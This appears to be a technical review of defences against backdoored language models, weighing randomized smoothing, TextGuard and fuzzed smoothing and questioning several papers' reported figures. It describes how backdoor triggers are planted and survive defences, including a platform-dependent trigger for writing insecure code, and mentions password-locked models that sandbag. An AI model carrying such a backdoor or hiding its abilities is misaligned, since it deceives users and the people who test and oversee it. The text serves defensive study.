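A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Researchers usually measure a trigger in text by counting the edits needed to turn the clean text into the triggered one, where an edit inserts, deletes, replaces or swaps tokens. This count has little to do with meaning. Inserting a meaningless "cf" into a film review counts as one edit, and so does replacing "great" with "awful", which reverses the verdict. A classifier that ignores every one-word edit will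 therefore get some reviews wrong.

In *CLIBE*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) call a backdoor "dynamic" if its trigger is a style or a grammatical construction. Rewriting a sentence in the style of the Bible may change nearly every word, so a guarantee that holds for only a few edits doesn't cover it. If the trigger is a topic, it may be impossible to remove without changing what the text is about.

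A trigger word can also draw a backdoored model's attention away from the rest of the sentence. Lyu examined attention heads, the components that determine how much each word influences the others, in such models. In one example, a head that normally focused on "brilliant" in a review shifted to the trigger word "entirely". Adding noise to the other words may therefore do little to weaken the trigger.

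Generated text is also harder to certify, because two runs of a chatbot rarely produce the same paragraph and so there is usually no majority output. With a sentiment classifier, which has two possible answers, a defender can take a majority vote over noisy copies of an input. A defender could certify a narrower property of generated text, such as whether a separate checker classifies it as harmful, but the certificate would then cover only the checker's verdict.

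Experimenters also have to define success differently for language models. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) counts how often triggered prompts produce the attacker's target response and how often ordinary prompts do. It also tests the model on knowledge, mathematics and coding to check whether the defence has damaged it.

### Substitutes for pixel noise

The defender can delete random words, hide them behind a blank token or replace them with synonyms. If each word has a 10% chance of deletion, a one-word trigger survives in about 90% of the altered copies, so the attacker still wins a majority vote among them. For most copies to lose the trigger, the deletion rate must exceed 50%, which removes more than half of the text. If the attacker inserts the trigger twice and either occurrence is enough to activate the backdoor, the rate must exceed 71%.

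Some measured results are better than this suggests, though still not good. In *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing*, He, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of text noise on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The classifier was BERT-base, an older language model with 110 million weights. The strongest attack, RIPPLe, plants the backdoor in the weights of a pre-trained model so that it survives fine-tuning. Without a defence, attack success and clean accuracy were both 92%. Random masking reduced attack success to 58% and synonym swaps to 61%, but both lowered clean accuracy to 83%.

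Random changes to the model's structure achieved less against grammatical or stylistic triggers. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025) removed random attention heads from a backdoored BERT to make several versions, then combined their answers. The share of triggered negative reviews that the model labelled positive fell from 41.7% to 37.5% for a grammatical trigger and from 35.4% to 32.3% for a stylistic one. Both changes are about as large as the margins of error. Fine-tuning alone, at a higher learning rate, lowered the shares further, to 33.4% and 28.2%.

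Adding noise to the embeddings instead does not solve the problem, because noise small enough to keep "great" distinct from "awful" will usually keep the trigger "cf" distinct from both. An inserted word also shifts every later word by one position, so the total change to the embedded text can be much larger than the norm of one embedding.

### Synonym noise and inserted words

In *CROWD*, Sun, Sen and Ruan (2024) replace words in the training data and the test input with random synonyms, chosen with probabilities based on how similar the candidate words are. They tested this on BERT against four attacks: inserted nonsense words, an inserted sentence, a grammatical construction and a change of style. They report certified accuracy of 66% to 89% across three datasets, far higher than the image certificates achieved against comparable attacks.

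These figures don't follow from the paper's theorem. Like *RAB*'s general theorem, it requires the noisy versions of the clean data to overlap with the noisy versions of the triggered data. Synonym swaps never add or remove a word, so they can't turn "I loved every minute" into "I loved cf every minute". The noisy versions of the two therefore never overlap, and the theorem certifies nothing. The same happens with *RAB*'s uniform noise when the trigger is wider than the noise. The theorem would cover a change of style or grammar only if the change replaced words one for one with listed synonyms.

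The measured attack success is also hard to interpret. In five of the twelve comparisons, it equals the share of clean inputs that the model misclassified, to within 0.01 percentage points. Measurements on two different sets of inputs are unlikely to agree so closely, so these may be the same measurement reported twice. In three others, certified accuracy and attack success add up to more than 100%, which is impossible if both describe the same triggered inputs from outside the target class. In the remaining four, attack success fell from 76–100% to 6–21%. These four results are some evidence that synonym noise can disrupt a backdoor, but they do not show that it can guarantee protection against inserted words.

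### Dividing the words among classifiers

*TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) obtains a guarantee without adding noise. A fixed rule, called a hash function, assigns every word to one of several groups. Each group has its own classifier, which uses only that group's words in training and at test time. The classifiers then vote on the label.

A trigger of two words can reach at most two groups, wherever the attacker puts it and however often it appears. Suppose nine classifiers, one per group, vote 7 to 2. Changing two votes makes it 5 to 4, which leaves the answer the same, but changing three would reverse it. The guarantee therefore covers triggers up to a certain length, in both the training data and the test input. It covers only the effect of the trigger words, because a label that the attacker has changed goes into every group with its example.

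Using more groups can protect against longer triggers, but each classifier then sees fewer words and training takes more computation. He and colleagues used 20 classifiers for *TextGuard* in their comparison, to match their own method. SST-2 sentences average 19 words, so each classifier would have seen about one word per sentence. This probably explains much of the fall in clean accuracy, from 92% to 75% under RIPPLe. Fewer groups would have tested *TextGuard*'s accuracy more fairly, though its guarantee would have covered only shorter triggers.

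### Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing

He and colleagues' own method is for a user who downloads a pre-trained model that may contain a backdoor and fine-tunes it on trusted data. The name comes from fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it many altered inputs to see which ones make it misbehave. The method combines noise on the weights with noise on the text:

1. At every step of fine-tuning, limit the overall length of the weights and add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 to the ten layers nearest the output.
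2. After fine-tuning, make 20 copies of the model with fresh noise on the same layers. *CRFL* adds noise to a shared model in much the same way.
3. For each input text, search for the segment most likely to contain a trigger. The program divides the text into smaller and smaller segments, makes a random edit in one of them and measures how far the model's predicted probabilities move. It returns more often to segments where edits had a large effect, but still tries the ones it has visited least.
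4. Make random versions of the text, editing words in the suspicious segments with a high probability and other words with a low one. Discard any version that differs too much from the original.
5. Let the 20 copies of the model vote on these versions.

The third step is meant to avoid the problem with random deletion. If the search finds the trigger, the defender can change it in nearly every copy and leave the rest of the sentence mostly intact. In two of the paper's examples, the search isolated the inserted tokens "mn" and "bb" within ten rounds.

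These are the results for BERT-base on SST-2. LWP and BadPre are two other attacks on pre-trained models.

| Attack | Attack success, undefended | With *TextGuard* | With fuzzed smoothing | Clean accuracy, *TextGuard* | Clean accuracy, fuzzed smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIPPLe | 92% | 53% | 45% | 75% | 82% |
| LWP | 89% | 48% | 34% | 76% | 86% |
| BadPre | 87% | 34% | 19% | 86% | 92% |

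Fuzzed smoothing beat *TextGuard* in every row, but attack success under RIPPLe was still 45%. That figure probably overstates how often the backdoor worked. In a two-class task, every triggered input from outside the target class gets either the right answer or the attacker's, so accuracy and attack success on those inputs must add up to 100%. Under RIPPLe they add up to 118%, so the test must have included inputs from the target class. If half the test inputs were from that class, the defended model gave the attacker's answer on about 22% of the others, compared with 95% for the undefended model.

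The BadPre figures can't be reconciled in this way. The undefended results imply that at least 41% of the test inputs belonged to the target class. A defended model with the reported 91% accuracy would then give the target answer on at least 32% of all inputs, but the paper reports 19%. The ranking of the defences may still be right, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

Fuzzed smoothing was less effective against a grammatical trigger than against inserted words. When the attacker used particular sentence structures as the trigger, the defence reduced attack success from 91% to 42%, and clean accuracy fell to 85%.

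He and colleagues also removed parts of the defence to see what each contributed. Under RIPPLe, attack success rose from 45% to 49% without the targeted text noise and to 51% without the weight step, so either part alone gave most of the protection. The amount of weight noise made little difference. Under BadPre, raising σ from 0.005 to 0.04 increased attack success slightly, from 18.5% to 20.2%, but removing the whole weight step raised it to 27.9%. That step also limits the length of the weights, so the limit may help more than the noise.

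### How many trigger tokens the bound covers

The paper's theorem starts with a cautious lower limit, p, on the share of votes for the winning answer. It then subtracts the probability that the random edits miss at least one token of the trigger. If each of n trigger tokens is edited with probability ω, the prediction is certified when

p − (1 − ωⁿ) > 0.5

When all 20 copies agree, p is 0.861 at 95% confidence. With ω = 0.9, the left side is 0.517 for a four-token trigger and 0.451 for a five-token one, so the bound covers triggers of up to four tokens. Even with unlimited unanimous votes, it would cover only up to six. The bound depends heavily on the search, since it would cover just one token if the edit probability were 0.7.

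However, only two of the four kinds of edit, deletion and replacement, remove a token such as "cf" from the text. Inserting another word next to it or swapping it with a neighbour leaves it there. If the program chooses the four kinds equally often, a token that it edits with probability 0.9 disappears with probability only 0.45. The formula then certifies nothing, even for a single token and with unlimited votes.

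The bound also holds only if the search finds the trigger, although the theorem is supposed to cover every trigger up to the certified length. He et al. acknowledge that the search may miss some. An adaptive attacker could insert two copies of a trigger, either of which is enough to activate the backdoor. Editing one copy would then hardly change the prediction, so the search might give both a low score. Repetition helps image triggers survive damage in a similar way.

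Even a successful search causes a problem for the proof, because its result depends on the text. The program would choose different segments in the clean sentence and the triggered one, so their random versions would differ outside the trigger too, and the formula has no term for these extra differences. *Cert-SSBD*'s proof has a related gap because its noise levels depend on the data.

### The assumption about the clean model

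The theorem assumes that the smoothed model gives the same answer on a clean input as a model that never had a backdoor, and its formula doesn't measure how much the weight noise weakens the backdoor. A defender can't check the assumption, since no clean model is available for comparison.

He and colleagues argue that the assumption holds approximately if the learning rate is small enough, but their own results show that it often fails. Under RIPPLe, clean accuracy was 82.4% with the defence and 91.7% without it. If a clean model would also score about 91.7%, it and the defended model must disagree on at least 9% of clean inputs.

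An appendix contains a calculation meant to connect the weight noise to ordinary randomized smoothing. It shows that noisy weights and noisy data produce nearly the same average update during fine-tuning. But the noise averages zero, so by the same calculation training without noise would be equivalent too. A smoothing bound depends on how widely the noise spreads the results, which an average does not capture. For the finished model, the appendix assumes without proof that adding noise to the weights is equivalent to fine-tuning on noisy data. Even if that were true, noise on the fine-tuning data couldn't hide the attacker's triggers, because those data never contained them.

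### Certified radii that appear to come from testing

The reported radii are much larger than the worked example suggests. On SST-2 the average is 34.9% of the tokens in a text and the maximum is 48.6%, which is about nine words in a 19-word sentence. Even with a unanimous vote and perfect removal, ω would have to exceed 0.95 to certify nine words. The paper does not list ω among its settings.

He and colleagues describe the radius as the largest share of tokens that can change while the model still answers correctly with high probability. This sounds like the result of a search over tested changes rather than a calculation from the theorem. A search can only show that the tested changes did no harm, but a certificate must also cover untested ones, and there are far too many possible nine-word edits to test them all.

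The results are also inconsistent. The paper gives the largest radius on SST-2 as 48.6%, but reports that 53.8% of test inputs are certified when half the tokens change. No input should be certified at 50% if the maximum is 48.6%.

A certificate for this many edits would be undesirable for sentiment analysis anyway. In one of the paper's examples, someone changes "The movie is worth watching" to "The movie is not worth watching", and the undefended model labels the new sentence negative. The defended model flags "is not worth" as suspicious and restores the positive label. The paper counts this as a success, but a person who wrote that review would call it a mistake. The 94% "attack success" of such negations against the undefended model may mostly reflect the model correctly responding to the word "not".

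### Deleting words from a prompt

The harm from deleting words is easier to see in tests on generated answers. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that start with a blank answer and fill in its tokens over many steps, instead of writing from left to right. Training such a model already involves random noise, because the training program hides random tokens and the model learns to restore them.

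The attacker in this study controls training and makes that noise part of the backdoor. In poisoned examples, the trigger token replaces some of the blanks, and the model learns to turn it into the attacker's text. With a small model trained from scratch, this worked nearly every time at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. At a rate of 1% and with a 36-token target text, the new attack succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 53% for ordinary data poisoning.

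Cao and colleagues then backdoored LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a question-answering model with 8 billion weights, and the attack succeeded 100% of the time. As a defence, they randomly deleted 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the tokens in each prompt. At rates below 10%, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time in most cases. At 10% and above, fewer than 60% of the backdoored model's answers to ordinary questions were acceptable, down from more than 80%. The share of acceptable answers also fell below 70% for a clean model.

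This is roughly what one would expect, because deleting 10% of the tokens removes a one-token trigger in only about 10% of prompts but damages almost every question. Rewording the prompt was no better against an emoji trigger. It reduced attack success from 100% to 95%, while the share of acceptable answers fell from 83% to 66%.

Image classifiers can often recognise an object when a tenth of the image's pixels are missing, because neighbouring pixels are similar. A question has less redundancy, and a deleted word may be the one that determines the answer.

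### Weight and embedding noise in large generative models

Very few published trials from 2025 and 2026 test random weight noise against planted triggers in large generative models, and apparently none test adding random noise to embeddings during fine-tuning as a defence against them.

In a text-generation experiment, He et al. planted triggers in Llama 3 8B that made it write violent stories or offensive replies. Fuzzed smoothing cut attack success from 92% to 28% for stories and from 90% to 26% for dialogue. The paper does not explain how the method combines 20 different stories into one answer, so the voting theorem does not apply. It also does not separate the effects of the weight noise and the text noise. For the trigger "mn" in a story prompt, editing the suspicious word may have been enough to stop the attack.

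The defended model's stories reportedly scored 0.92 for word overlap with a clean model's, where 1 means identical. This is surprisingly high, because two models that continue a story independently would rarely agree that closely. The pair of stories printed in the paper scores only about 0.65 by the same measure.

*FloatDoor* (2026) gives a cleaner test of weight noise, but with an unusual trigger. Computing platforms round numbers slightly differently, and the attacker trains the model to respond to these differences so that its behaviour depends on the platform. For example, it might write insecure code on only one platform. The researchers added Gaussian noise to every weight of the trained model and measured how reliably it still produced the right marker for each platform.

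| Standard deviation of weight noise | Marker accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 0.0003 | 65% |
| 0.001 and above | below 12% |
| 0.01 | chance level, with the model's general abilities destroyed |

Noise disrupted this backdoor, but a simpler change, setting the smallest 10% of the weights to zero, worked better. It reduced marker accuracy to below 1% and changed scores on two general benchmarks by less than one percentage point. The backdoor relies on tiny rounding differences, so it is probably much more fragile than one activated by a word. *FloatDoor* also leaves the study of attackers who prepare for such defences to future work.

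He and colleagues used the most damaging noise level in that test, 0.01, on Llama 3 8B and reported little loss of quality. They added the noise to only ten of the model's 32 layers, which may explain some of the difference. A noise level that suits one model can ruin another, so the results for BERT do not reliably predict how noise will affect larger models.

Optimised perturbations of embeddings have received more attention than random ones. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes EmbedX, an attack whose trigger is a learned embedding vector instead of a particular word. Synonyms and translations can activate the backdoor, which stays effective after further fine-tuning. EmbedX substantially weakened BEEAR, the defence that trains a model against computed perturbations. Random embedding noise has not yet been tested against this kind of attack.

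Other researchers use noise to find a backdoor rather than remove it. *BadWindtunnel* (2025) trains a temporary model under heavy noise and records how its confidence in each example varies. Poisoned texts are easier to learn and withstand noise better, so the defender can identify them without adding noise to the final model. Attackers therefore face the same dilemma as they do with images, because a trigger that resists noise is easier to detect. The method reduced attack success by 21% more on average than the next-best defence, but it requires access to the poisoned training data.

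*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) adds random noise to the weights of trained models that hide their abilities. Some of these models are "password-locked": they perform well only when the prompt contains a password, which acts as a trigger for good performance. Noise can disrupt the hiding mechanism and reveal the ability. An ordinary backdoor instead hides harmful behaviour behind normal behaviour, so this result does not show that weight noise would remove one.
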